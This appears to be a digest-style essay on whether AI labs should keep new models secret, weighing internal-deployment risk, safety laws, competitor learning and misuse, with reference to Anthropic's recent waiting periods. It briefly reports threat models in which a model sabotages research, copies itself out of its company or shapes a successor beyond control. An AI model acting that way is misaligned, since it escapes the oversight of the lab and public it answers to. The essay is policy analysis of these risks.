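A lab that says nothing about a new model avoids hype, but it can hide danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while only staff are using it. Tests just before launch would come too late to prevent this. If the lab has kept the model secret, the public is taking a risk it doesn't know about.

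AI Futures Notes goes further, arguing that a lab shouldn't delay a public launch unless it also slows its development and internal use of AI. If a misaligned model does the research that produces its successor, the successor may already be beyond control by the time anyone considers releasing it. A long gap between private and public models also gives the lab's leaders more power and leaves everyone else less time to react. Some safety laws could accidentally widen this gap. California's, for instance, requires a company to publish a risk assessment before it releases a powerful model, which gives the company a reason to delay the release while it keeps using the model internally.

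The argument has limits, and AI Futures Notes admits most of them. Competitors can learn from a released model, which may be the biggest drawback. A public model can help terrorists as well as scientists, and defending against a biological weapon may be harder than fixing software. So a lab might reasonably hold back a model that could help people make such weapons, even if that leaves the public less informed.

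By this standard, Anthropic's steps in November were better than its handling of Mythos. Those steps delayed the training of one model and the use of others to build their successors, which is where AI Futures Notes thinks the danger begins. But 14 days is a very short wait, and Anthropic doesn't have to tell the public anything during it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's prospectus that its core business plan still depends on AI that improves AI, so it has a strong reason to keep such waits short.

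Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy makes loss of control and concentration of power more likely. He used to fear that announcing milestones would make competitors race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models a lab uses internally.

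One reader objected that this could show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money. Another replied that people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. The reply is close to Christiano's argument and is most convincing for test results, which show what a model can do but reveal little about how to build it. A lab that thinks even test results would help competitors too much could share them confidentially with a regulator. The government would then know about the danger, but voters would have to trust it to act.
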